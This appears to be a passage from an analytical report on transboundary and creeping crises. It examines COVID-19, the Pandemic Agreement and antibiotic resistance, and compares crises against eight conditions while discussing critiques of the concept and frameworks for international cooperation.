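The largest mobilisation measure was a €750 billion recovery fund, for which the Commission borrowed on financial markets. EU leaders agreed on the fund in July 2020 (Boin and Rhinard date the agreement to mid-2021). The Commission also bought vaccines for all member states through joint negotiations. The fund and the vaccine contracts were major changes in what the EU does, but leaders made little effort to explain who would gain or lose.

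*The COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on EU crises, gives a less flattering picture of the early months than Boin and Rhinard do. In its account, most governments looked bad but the EU "was most noticeable for its absence". The chapter concerns public health, where the EU has few powers, whereas Boin and Rhinard look at all its policies and base much of their favourable verdict on money and loosened rules. Both assessments can therefore be right. But Boin and Rhinard's own test of mobilisation is how quickly the EU can assemble what member states request, and Italy requested masks. On that measure the EU failed when it mattered most, even though its financial response was quick and large. Boin and Rhinard describe their analysis as an illustration of the criteria, not a systematic study.

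### The amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments responded to the pandemic by amending the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopting a new Pandemic Agreement in 2025. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, recounts that the United States initiated the amendments but later rejected them.

The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. The director-general can now use the word "pandemic", which many people were waiting to hear in February 2020, while these harms are still only a high risk. But the disease must first qualify as an emergency under the old procedure, and member states rejected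 a proposal for an earlier, lower-level alert. WHO's recommendations are still not binding. The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and they set up a committee of states that can discuss how well the regulations are being applied but cannot enforce them.

According to the South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, amendments to the regulations bind every member state that does not reject them in time, while the Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it. Eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven, including Germany and Canada, did so because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they intend to accept them later. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political objections, mainly about sovereignty.

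WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States sent no delegates to the assembly, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Countries formally adopt WHO’s pandemic agreement for future pandemics*. The Agreement states explicitly that WHO cannot order a country to change its laws or policies, close its borders, require vaccination or impose a lockdown, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). States therefore keep these powers, which they used too late in 2020.

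The Agreement's main innovation is an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, which WHO would distribute according to risk and need. The exchange is a response to the very unequal distribution of vaccines during COVID-19.

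The details go in an annex, which countries must adopt before they can sign the Agreement. Countries were due to consider the annex in May 2026 but had not reached consensus by November. African countries insist that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits must have equal weight. They propose that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that manufacturers get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

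One objection is that companies may find genetic sequences elsewhere. Another concern is speed. Scientists could start designing COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020 partly because anyone could download the sequence. But Pakistan, speaking for its region, argued in November that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. Both arguments are plausible. A contract signed before an outbreak would cause much less delay than one negotiated during it, so the timing of contracts may matter more than the principle behind them.

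*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing basic points, including what a country must do when it detects a pathogen and which laboratories and databases would take part. They now aim to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty of this kind, took effect about two years after its adoption.

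### The pandemic against the eight conditions

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Yes | The virus reached nearly every country, and the measures against it affected schools, trade, borders and public budgets. |
| No clear start or end | Yes | Nobody knows when the first person caught the virus. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, but the virus still circulates. |
| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Yes | Experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and then cases outside China doubled about every five days. |
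| Obscure causes | Partly | Scientists identified the virus within days, but its origin and the ways it spread were uncertain for much longer. |
| Absent authority | Partly | WHO could declare an emergency but could not direct the response. Governments had ample power at home and none over their neighbours. |
| Information mismatch | Partly | Warnings reached governments in time, but health officials could not get political leaders to act on them, and the Commission did not know that Europe was short of equipment. |
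| No ready-made solution | Partly | Isolation and contact tracing worked where governments used them early, but there was no vaccine until the end of 2020. |
| Shared urgency | From March 2020 | WHO's declaration in January did not create it, and it faded in some countries before the second wave. |

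## Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance has developed far more slowly than COVID-19 did. It has been building since doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s. It now kills more than a million people a year, but no single event has turned it into an emergency, and most governments do not treat it as one.

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them growing. Bacteria are resistant if they survive a dose that would normally cure the infection. The wider term, antimicrobial resistance, also covers viruses, fungi and parasites, as WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* explains. Surgery and chemotherapy leave patients open to infection, so they rely on working antibiotics.

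### How resistance builds up and spreads

Bacteria multiply fast, and chance mutations make a few of them resistant. An antibiotic then removes their competitors, so a rare trait can quickly become dominant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient carries a billion bacteria, of which a thousand are resistant, and a course of antibiotics kills 99.99 per cent of the rest. About 100,000 ordinary bacteria survive alongside the thousand resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred. If the population regrows in those proportions and the patient takes the drug again, about 99 per cent of the survivors are resistant. The example leaves out the immune system, which clears many survivors in a healthy patient.

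Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria. A harmless microbe in a pig's gut may become resistant on a farm and later pass the gene to a microbe that causes disease in people.

Resistant bacteria spread through food, water and travellers, and on hospital equipment and the hands of staff. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) points out that dirty water and poor sanitation help them spread. In her chapter of Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), Alina Engström follows a gene that makes bacteria resistant to carbapenems, which doctors keep as a last resort. The gene was first found in 2007 in a patient in India. Researchers found it in surface water in Indian cities in 2010, and less than three years later it had reached the High Arctic, where hardly anyone lives.

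### Reasonable decisions, harmful total

A doctor often can't tell whether bacteria are causing a patient's fever, and laboratory tests take a day or more. An antibiotic costs little and might save the patient's life, while the extra resistance it causes is tiny and mostly harms other people, later. Prescribing one "just in case" is therefore sensible for this patient. So is choosing a broad-spectrum drug, which kills many kinds of bacteria and selects for resistance in all of them.

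Farmers have used antibiotics to make animals grow faster and to prevent infections in crowded barns. A farmer who stops using them while the neighbours continue has higher costs than they do but gets the same price for the meat.

Drug companies kept pace with resistance between about 1940 and 1960, then moved to more profitable medicines. Engström reports that no one discovered a new class of antibacterial drugs between 1987 and 2011. Antibiotics are less profitable partly because a patient takes one for a week but may take a blood-pressure pill for thirty years. Doctors also rightly hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep them effective, which keeps sales low. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

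The ten bank supervisors in the earlier example would have acted differently if they had seen all ten contracts. Information would help much less with antibiotic resistance, because a farmer who understood the problem perfectly would still lose money by being the only one to give up antibiotics.

Many people in poor countries die because they cannot get antibiotics, so reducing use everywhere is not the answer. But overuse is also common. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data.

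### How many people it kills

Most published figures come from a British government review that was led by the economist Jim O'Neill and ended in 2016, and from two studies published in *The Lancet* in 2022 and 2024.

| Estimate | Deaths | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill review | 700,000 a year, rising to 10 million a year by 2050 | Some bacteria, plus HIV, tuberculosis and malaria |
| *Lancet*, 2022 | 1.27 million caused and 4.95 million associated, in 2019 | Bacteria |
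| *Lancet*, 2024 | 1.14 million caused and 4.71 million associated, in 2021 | Bacteria |
| *Lancet*, 2024, forecast | 39.1 million caused, 2025–2050 | Bacteria |

The *Lancet* researchers counted deaths in two ways. Deaths caused by resistance are those that would not have happened if the drugs had worked against the same infections. Associated deaths are those that would not have happened if the patients had never been infected. The second count includes the first, so a summary in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) is wrong to describe the 4.7 million associated deaths as "others". The first count is the better measure of what resistance adds, because many patients with a resistant infection would have died even if the drugs had worked.

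The 2024 study used 520 million records from 204 countries and territories, but the records are sparse in many poor countries, and statistical models fill the gaps. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) gives the forecast's range as 33 million to about 46 million deaths. That range covers uncertainty within the model but not surprises, such as a very contagious bacterium that no drug can treat.

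O'Neill's figure of 10 million deaths a year is much less reliable. It assumes that resistance rises sharply and infection rates double, and it is about five times the 2024 study's forecast for 2050 (1.9 million). Engström's chapter still uses it, and cites a warning that resistance will make COVID-19 "look tame". The 2024 study only partly supports that warning. WHO estimates that the pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or over 7 million a year. Resistance may kill more people in total by 2050, but deaths would average 1.5 million a year, a rate that is much easier to ignore.

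WHO's newest surveillance report, published in October 2025, found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics (AMR Insights, *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide*, 2025). The share was up to one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean and one in five in Africa. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the bacterium-drug combinations that WHO monitors, typically by 5 to 15 per cent a year.

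These rates probably overstate the problem where tests are scarce, because laboratories there mostly test patients who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed. The data cover more than 23 million infections from 104 countries but omit some places entirely, and AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) notes gaps in Africa, the Americas and parts of Asia.

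The death toll for 2021 was slightly lower despite rising resistance because deaths also depend on how many people fall ill, and pandemic restrictions suppressed infections other than COVID-19 that year. Since 1990, vaccines and cleaner water have helped to cut deaths from resistance among children under five by more than half, while such deaths among people over 70 have risen by more than 80 per cent.

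### Outbreaks and bursts of attention

Engström treats outbreaks of resistant infections as precursor events, smaller incidents that foreshadow a creeping crisis. In the early 2000s, resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that infects hospital patients, caused scattered outbreaks in New York. It spread through the United States, reached France in 2005 with a patient who had been hospitalised in New York, and spread widely through Israeli hospitals in 2006. Israel's health ministry had no system for detecting or stopping it, so infection-control specialists began to meet, share data and agree on measures. From March 2007 a national programme isolated carriers and gave them separate nurses, and the rate of new cases fell by nearly 80 per cent in 14 months.

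A different outbreak began in Pakistan in 2016. By 2018 the country had reported 8,188 cases of typhoid, of which 5,274 were extensively drug-resistant. Six travellers carried the resistant strain to Britain and the United States.

Attention to antibiotic resistance came in bursts that only occasionally coincided with outbreaks and rarely led to strong national measures. Newspapers began writing about "killer superbugs" in 1997. WHO's member states took up resistance in 1998, and the EU started a surveillance network the same year. In 2014, David Cameron, then British prime minister, warned of a return to "the dark ages of medicine". WHO's members adopted a global action plan in 2015, the UN held a high-level meeting in 2016, and the G7 and G20 both discussed the subject. After two decades of awareness campaigns, many people still thought that antibiotics cure viral infections.

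Israel only loosely fits the point that Boin and colleagues repeat in the book's conclusion, that success against a symptom draws attention away from the threat. Mitchell Schwaber, one of the specialists there, later helped draft worldwide guidelines for WHO.

The word "precursor" is also a little misleading because it suggests that the real crisis is still to come, whereas resistance already kills more people each year than malaria does. The *Lancet* forecast shows a steady rise in deaths to 2050, with no tipping point. A sudden escalation is possible, but the evidence for one is much weaker than the evidence for continued slow harm.

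### Dependence on the cause

Boin and colleagues also use the book to develop their idea that societies tolerate a threat when they depend on its cause. Politicians have little reason to dwell on a danger if removing its cause would require sacrifices that voters will not accept. The book quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's phrase "No solution, no problem". For example, people without clean water will not give up cheap antibiotics that keep them healthy today just because the drugs may stop working in twenty years.

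The dependence on antibiotics is real, although advocates sometimes exaggerate it. *AMR is BIG. Our response is BIGGER* (2026), from GARDP, a non-profit organisation that develops antibiotics, credits the drugs with adding 23 years to life expectancy over the last century. Some of that gain is surely due to vaccines, sanitation and better food.

Another chapter of the book, by Alexander Verdoes and Arjen Boin, describes knowing tolerance more clearly. For decades, gas extraction caused small earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen. Gas sales contributed to the national budget, and households in four countries relied on the gas for heating. Eric Wiebes, the minister responsible, said that nobody seriously considered stopping extraction before 2018. Ending the dependence meant expanding other supplies and waiting for foreign contracts to expire.

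Antibiotics fit this pattern less neatly. Health ministers may knowingly tolerate resistance, but a patient who takes antibiotics for a cold has misunderstood what they do. Dutch households needed the gas itself, whereas patients need antibiotics that work, so the people who depend on them most also have the most to gain from using them sparingly. Dependence explains why no government would ration antibiotics for pneumonia, but it is a poor reason to feed them to healthy chickens.

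### Four agencies and many ministries

Health ministries and WHO deal with human infections. Agriculture ministries, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) deal with antibiotics in livestock. Environment ministries and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) deal with drug residues and resistant bacteria in rivers. The four agencies work together as the Quadripartite, but none can give orders to a government or to the other three. A health minister who wants farms to use fewer antibiotics usually has to persuade the agriculture minister, whose job is to look after farmers.

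National action plans are meant to bring these ministries together. In a 2026 survey, 173 countries reported having one, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 per cent had both funded their plan and fully implemented it, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Only 36 per cent had a national reference laboratory that could test for the selected bacteria and fungi, against a target of 80 per cent by 2030. Just over half had systems to track resistance and antibiotic use. Governments graded themselves, so the true figures are probably lower. According to Fletcher, a draft text for the December 2026 ministerial conference in Abuja puts the share of adequately financed plans at only about 10 per cent.

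In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding political declaration that promises to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. The 2021 estimate is already halfway to that target, but the fall reflects revised methods and the effect of the pandemic, so it is weak evidence that policy is working. Negotiators also replaced a proposed 30 per cent cut in antibiotic use on farms with an unverifiable promise to reduce it "meaningfully".

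The declaration invited the four agencies to set up an independent scientific panel in 2025. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR argues in *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)* that the data are often scattered across sectors, so policymakers struggle to compare solutions. Global Strategy Lab (2025) reviewed a draft in which 30 experts in human, animal, plant and environmental health would make the panel's decisions, and governments would be less directly involved than in an earlier version. This would protect the panel's independence, but governments may find it easier to ignore advice they had no part in.

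South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) gave 10 December 2025 as the panel's planned launch date. Eleven months later, the agencies were still expected to establish it "later this year", according to Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026). One difficulty was that the UN's invitation did not settle who had the legal authority to create such a body, according to GARDP's *Why the IPEA Matters Now*. The lack of clear authority has therefore delayed the panel, even though it would only give advice.

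Ministers are due to meet in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026. Adebowale-Tambe (2026), in *What to expect as Nigeria hosts Africa's first global ministerial conference*, expects them to discuss money and accountability. The agencies that would have to follow up are short of money, and Fletcher reports doubts about their leadership.

### Where antibiotic use fell

Britain reduced antibiotic use on farms without an acute emergency forcing it to act, although Cameron's warning and O'Neill's review had drawn attention to antibiotic resistance. Sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals fell from about 62 milligrams per kilogram of livestock in 2014 to about 26 in 2022, a drop of 59 per cent. Farms met the government's 2018 target of 50 milligrams two years early, and farmers, vets and food companies then agreed on separate targets for each kind of livestock.

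Several things made the task easier than most. Farmers could replace some of the drugs with vaccines and better hygiene. The targets applied to a whole industry, so a farmer who used less did not bear the cost alone. Progress was also easy to measure.

Results in people were much poorer. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a British parliamentary report, found very little progress on resistant infections in humans, although the government had spent over £560 million on its programme in four years. The 2019–24 plan aimed to cut these infections by 10 per cent, while its successor aims only to prevent an increase. The committee partly blames hard-to-clean hospital buildings and too little use of diagnostic tests. The farm figures are therefore good evidence that a country can reduce antibiotic use, but much weaker evidence that doing so will quickly reduce human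 disease.

Under a subscription scheme, the health service in England now pays drug companies a fixed annual fee for a new antibiotic, however little of it doctors use, so a company can earn money from a drug that is kept in reserve. The committee calls the scheme world-leading, but Britain is too small a market to pay for the world's new antibiotics by itself.

### Resistance against the eight conditions

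Under the TransCrisis rule, antibiotic resistance is not yet a crisis, because it lacks shared urgency. Whether it is one under the 1989 definition, which considers only elites, is less certain. WHO calls resistance a "global crisis", and presidents and prime ministers have used similar words, but few have acted as if they believed it. The British government classifies resistance as a chronic risk. Resistance fits the definition of a creeping crisis, and individual outbreaks, such as Israel's, can be crises in the strict sense for the hospitals and ministries that face them.

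| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Yes | Resistant bacteria pass between countries and between hospitals, farms and rivers. |
| No clear start or end | Yes | Resistance has grown since the 1940s, and bacteria will keep evolving as long as people use antibiotics. |
| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Partly | The build-up is clear, but rapid escalation has so far been limited to particular outbreaks. |
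| Obscure causes | Mostly no | Scientists understand how resistance arises, though not how much farms, hospitals and the environment each contribute. |
| Absent authority | Yes | Governments can regulate use at home, but nobody can direct the response across countries and sectors. |
| Information mismatch | Yes | Health, farm and environmental data are scattered, and many countries can't test for resistance properly. |
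| No ready-made solution | Partly | Vaccines, hygiene, testing and careful prescribing all slow resistance, but none of them ends it. |
| Shared urgency | No | Experts and international bodies are alarmed, while most governments and citizens are not. |

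## What the four crises share, where they differ and how to prepare

All four crises crossed national borders and policy domains. On the other seven conditions they differ.

| Condition | Ash cloud | Financial crisis | COVID-19 | Antibiotic resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No clear start or end | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow build-up, then rapid escalation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
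| Obscure causes | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly no |
| Absent authority | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Information mismatch | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No ready-made solution | Yes, until 20 April | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Shared urgency | Yes | From September 2008 | From March 2020 | No |

The financial crisis comes closest to meeting all eight conditions, and it is the only one whose causes stayed unclear while officials were fighting it. Meeting more conditions does not make a crisis more severe. The ash cloud meets five, if six days without a solution is long enough to count, and it mostly caused delays and financial losses. COVID-19 meets only three outright and killed millions. Because all four crises are standard examples in this literature, the comparison cannot show how many ordinary emergencies would meet just as many conditions.

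Authorities seem to act together when they share a sense of urgency. Transport ministers agreed on ash zones five days after the eruption, the Federal Reserve lifted the limit on the dollars it would supply to four central banks within a month of Lehman's failure, and EU governments adopted a joint COVID-19 strategy in the week after WHO used the word "pandemic". Despite decades of warnings, antibiotic resistance has produced neither shared urgency nor a strong joint response. Four cases can't prove that urgency causes cooperation. The causation may also run the other way, if politicians call a problem urgent only once they have something to offer.

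### How authority and information fail

Authority can be missing. Nobody could order both American and British officials to save Lehman Brothers, and nobody could send German masks to Italy. Authority can also be split, as it is among the health, agriculture and environment ministries, which each control part of antibiotic policy. Or a body can have formal authority without the means to use it. The Office of Thrift Supervision lacked the expertise to supervise AIG, and Louisiana's governor could declare an emergency but not reconnect power lines.

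These failures need different fixes. In the ash crisis, nobody could change the common rule alone, but the ministers together had enough power to replace it by agreement, so a video conference was enough. AIG's supervisor lacked people who understood credit default swaps, and neither a video conference nor wider legal powers would have fixed that.

Decision-makers can also lack usable information for several reasons. Sometimes nobody has collected it, as with the concentration of ash inside the cloud, or resistant infections in countries without laboratories. Sometimes the people who have it don't share it, as when engine makers feared liability, or because national laws still stop financial regulators from sharing data. And sometimes it reaches the right people in a form they cannot use, such as a report of a broken levee that does not mention that the city is flooding. New sensors and databases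 help mainly when nobody has collected the information.

The early weeks of COVID-19 fit none of these descriptions very well, because the warnings were timely and clear but political leaders did not act on them. More detection would probably not have made them act. Boin counted more than 100 detection and early-warning mechanisms in the EU in 2018 and remarked that nobody knows whether they work.

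### Whether the concept is too broad

Every crisis in the table crossed boundaries, so that feature doesn't distinguish them. Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues argue in *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, a paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, that the concept of a transboundary crisis has this same problem. Hardly any crisis stays within one area and one sector, and few erupt without some build-up, so researchers call almost every crisis both transboundary and creeping.

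They blame definitions that combine separate things. "Transboundary" can mean that many decision-makers and jurisdictions are involved, which they call a polycentric crisis. It can also mean contagion, in which trouble in one place causes trouble in another. A crisis can have either feature without the other. The ash cloud involved dozens of decision-makers but little contagion, because the wind carried the ash to each country. The run on short-term bank funding would have been contagious even under a single worldwide regulator.

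The term "transboundary" groups political borders with the lines between policy domains, though the two are unrelated. The crisis in Louisiana after Hurricane Gustav crossed many policy domains without crossing a national border. "Creeping" has the same defect, according to Mastroianni and colleagues, because it covers both threats that arrive unnoticed and threats in plain sight, and both crises that grow steadily and crises that come in waves. Antibiotic resistance grows steadily in plain sight, whereas COVID-19 came in waves.

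This is a good objection to "transboundary" as a category, and Lodge partly concedes it in the TransCrisis summary, writing that very few crises lack transboundary characteristics. It is weaker against an ideal type, which allows for degrees. Listing the conditions separately also answers part of the objection, because the four crises then look quite different. But the eight conditions still combine two kinds of boundary in one item, and none covers contagion. This matters in practice because disconnecting two banks can stop losses from spreading between them but does not reduce the number of governments that have to agree on a rule.

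A simpler objection is that such crises are old. Boin accepts this and mentions the plague, the influenza of 1918, food shortages in the Roman Empire and the two world wars. An optimist might add that Western countries have managed the really big threats since 1945. Boin answers that international systems have many more connections than before, problems have become more complex, and more organisations are involved in them. Even if the pessimists are only half right, he writes, it is fair to ask whether governments are prepared. That is a reasonable argument for preparing, but Boin gives no figures showing that transboundary crises have become more frequent.

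Transboundary crises would be hard to count because researchers apply the definition so differently. Boin, Busuioc and Groenleer (2014), in *Building European Union capacity to manage transboundary crises*, wrote that Europe had recently seen "a substantial number" of them. A year later, Boin and colleagues in the TransCrisis project conceded that Europe "has not undergone many". By 2018, Lodge was describing nearly all crises as having transboundary features. The 2015 migration crisis came between the last two statements, but one crisis can't account for the difference between them.

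Despite their concession, the TransCrisis researchers think Europe will probably see more of these crises, because its economies are becoming more complex and interconnected and threats such as climate change, new technologies and new forms of terrorism are growing. They call this a starting assumption. The number of official crises could also rise without any increase in danger. Boin and Lodge (2018), in *Future Research Recommendations*, warn of "crisisfication", in which an institution that has built crisis rooms and early-warning systems starts looking for problems to use them on.

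### Eighty-one crises as decision-makers saw them

Outside observers usually decide what counts as a crisis, but Hermann and Dayton (2009), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, tried to find out how crises looked to the people in charge. They used a collection of case studies at Syracuse University. Graduate students wrote the studies to a fixed outline, choosing events that the literature and informed observers regarded as transboundary crises. Reviewers discarded about 30 per cent of the studies as superficial or incomplete. Two trained coders then turned each remaining study into data, and a working group settled their disagreements.

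Decision-makers saw a serious threat in 77 of the resulting 81 cases. Hermann and Dayton sorted these 77 by whether decision-makers had expected the triggering event and whether they thought they had time to respond.

| How decision-makers saw the event | Cases | Power moved to top leaders | Unclear who was in charge | Unsure how to resolve it | Credible with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
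| Expected, with time to act | 39 | 46% | 71% | 73% | 61% |
| Surprise, with time to act | 16 | 67% | 65% | 90% | 44% |
| Expected, little time | 7 | 67% | 46% | 62% | 57% |
| Surprise, little time | 15 | 61% | 47% | 53% | 89% |

Only 15 cases, about a fifth, combined threat, urgency and surprise, the three features that much of the crisis literature uses to define a crisis. In 55 cases (71 per cent), decision-makers thought they had time. A chief of staff to Lithuania's prime minister told Hermann and Dayton that threats of this kind were everyday work. If a crisis requires urgency, most of these events were not crises to the people managing them, at least at the start.

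Decision-makers were least sure who was in charge when they had seen the threat coming and had time to deal with it. Hermann and Dayton suggest that such events may not be dramatic enough for top leaders to take over, or may involve so many organisations from the start that none is clearly responsible. Both explanations fit antibiotic resistance quite well.

Surprise combined with little time to decide had the opposite effect. Leaders in those 15 cases quickly settled on a single view of what was happening, and 71 per cent of them made decisions that followed from earlier ones. They had high public credibility, and 53 per cent judged their own decisions at least moderately successful. Hermann and Dayton worry that bad news does not easily reach such a small, confident group. Leaders who were surprised but had time were the most likely to consider several options, and the public trusted them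 least.

Having a plan can give leaders false confidence. George W. Bush expected Hurricane Katrina to be serious and believed that the Department of Homeland Security had plans for it. The plan for New Orleans was to evacuate people by car, but many of those who stayed behind were poor, elderly or sick.

There is reason for some caution about the percentages. Hermann and Dayton accepted a link as significant if chance would produce it up to one time in ten, a looser standard than the usual one in twenty. They report that 92 per cent of decision-makers in the group of seven cases had a dominant view of the crisis. Counting each case once cannot produce that figure, so they must have counted something else, perhaps several decisions per case. The sample also includes the sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco, between American federal agents and armed groups. If those are transboundary crises, Mastroianni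 and colleagues are right about how broadly the term can be applied. The finding that most decision-makers did not feel rushed is more secure than the smaller differences between groups, because it rests on 55 of the 77 cases.

### When states cooperate

In *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis*, Blondin, Boin and Ekengren ask why European governments respond together to some crises and separately to others. They treat the joint response as a collective action problem, in which everybody gains if all contribute but each does better by leaving the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson made this idea famous in 1965.

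An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who is exposed to the crisis. Ten countries can each contribute €10 million to a joint response, and each contribution prevents €30 million of damage. If the damage would fall evenly, each contribution spares every country €3 million of damage. When all ten contribute, each spends €10 million and avoids €30 million of damage. But a country that stops contributing keeps €10 million and suffers only €3 million more damage, so all of them are tempted to stop. An enforceable agreement would solve this, and all ten have reason to sign it.

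Now suppose all the damage would fall on two frontline countries. Each contribution saves those two €15 million apiece and the other eight nothing. The eight have no reason to sign the agreement unless somebody compensates them. The frontline countries have reason to pay even if nobody else does, because each gets back €15 million for every €10 million it spends.

Blondin and colleagues expect cooperation to be more likely under these conditions:

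- The crisis affects the countries to a similar degree and in a similar way.
- A country cannot easily escape by cutting itself off, for example because the crisis threatens a shared institution it has invested in.
- Voters are not deeply divided over the response.
- Governments agree on the type of solution, which matters most when time is short.
- An international body can help them coordinate, and they are used to working together.

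Their main example of failure is Europe's migration crisis. Its causes were familiar, and Lodge concludes that governments had either failed to learn about them or deliberately looked away. Until 2011, a treaty between Italy and Libya held back migration across the central Mediterranean. After the fall of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, many more people attempted the crossing. In October 2013 Italy started Mare Nostrum, an operation to rescue people at sea, pursue smugglers and control the border. Other member states tolerated it but insisted that each country was responsible for guarding its own part of the EU's external border, and Italy acted alone, like a frontline country in the example.

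The EU agreed to share some of the work in November 2014, through a Frontex operation that put less emphasis on rescue. On 19 April 2015, more than 800 people died in a single shipwreck. As arrivals rose that year, Germany admitted Syrian refugees who had already passed through other member states, while Hungary built fences on its borders with Serbia and Croatia. In September, governments adopted quotas for relocating asylum seekers but applied them unevenly.

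Blondin and colleagues compare this with the euro crisis, in which governments argued bitterly but kept the currency together.

| Factor | Euro crisis | Migration crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Uneven, with Greece and Germany in very different positions | Uneven, with some countries on the route, some as destinations and others hardly affected |
| Cost of going it alone | High, because no formal procedure existed for leaving the euro and one departure threatened the whole currency | Low, because the rules of the Schengen area, where states have abolished border checks, allow temporary controls |
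| Public opinion | Broad support for keeping the euro | Divided: 94 per cent in Sweden and 28 per cent in the Czech Republic wanted their country to help refugees |
| Solution | Agreement on the goal, disagreement on the means | An EU directive of 2001 on mass arrivals, which governments did not activate |

Exposure was uneven in both crises, so it can't explain the difference by itself. How easily a government could act alone explains more. A government could close a border in a day and reopen it later, but it could not leave the euro temporarily. The directive also shows that having a plan is not enough. It went unused until March 2022, when governments activated it for people fleeing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and agreed far more about whom they wanted to help.

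European governments eventually cooperated on migration, but mainly to reduce arrivals. They strengthened the external border, exchanged more information and made an agreement with Turkey. According to IGCC's *Why isn’t there more international cooperation around migration*, states start to cooperate when the existing situation becomes more damaging to them, and a public backlash had made it damaging to the parties in power. Whether this counts as successful crisis management depends on whether the crisis was the number of people arriving or the danger they were in, which governments never agreed on.

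The framework fits the ash cloud fairly well. Most of Europe had lost its flights, no country could restore its air links by itself, and ministers were used to making aviation policy together. It also helps explain why the EU's response to COVID-19 improved. When Italy asked for masks, its outbreak was ahead of everyone else's, but by the time leaders agreed on the recovery fund, the pandemic had hit every member state.

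Antibiotic resistance is harder to explain. No country can cut itself off from resistant bacteria, which should encourage cooperation, yet cooperation is weak. Blondin and colleagues can explain this with a sequence of steps they add at the end. Governments must first share a sense that the problem is urgent, then accept that they cannot solve it alone, then believe that joint action would work, and finally have a way to organise it. Most governments do not yet share a sense that resistance is urgent.

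The framework has so many factors, and there are so few crises, that some combination of factors will fit almost any outcome. The researchers built it partly from the euro and migration crises, so its fit with those two is weak evidence for it. They describe their draft from about 2017 as theory that still needs testing. The published article, *Cooperation in the Face of Transboundary Crisis* (2020), also offers a framework for analysis.

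### Cutting connections or absorbing shocks

If failures travel through connections, an obvious remedy is to have fewer connections. Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* explained how failures spread, favoured decoupling, which means simplifying critical systems and isolating them from one another. Boin points out that professionals do this all the time. Network operators cut off infected computers, railways run reduced timetables during storms, and electricity companies keep lists of whom to supply first in a shortage. Boin also counts vaccination as decoupling, along with two political examples, border walls and Brexit.

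There is good evidence for narrow, temporary separation. Israeli hospitals sharply cut new cases of a resistant infection after they began isolating carriers. Broad separation can also do harm. When EU countries closed their borders to one another in 2020, they delayed deliveries of protective equipment. Closing Europe's airspace, an extreme form of separation, caused most of the damage in that crisis.

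Permanent decoupling also gives up the speed and low cost that led people to connect the systems. Boin still expects it to remain popular, because a wall is easy to understand and voters are uneasy about modern systems. Boin and colleagues observe that a border wall may work and win approval at home while making the crisis worse internationally.

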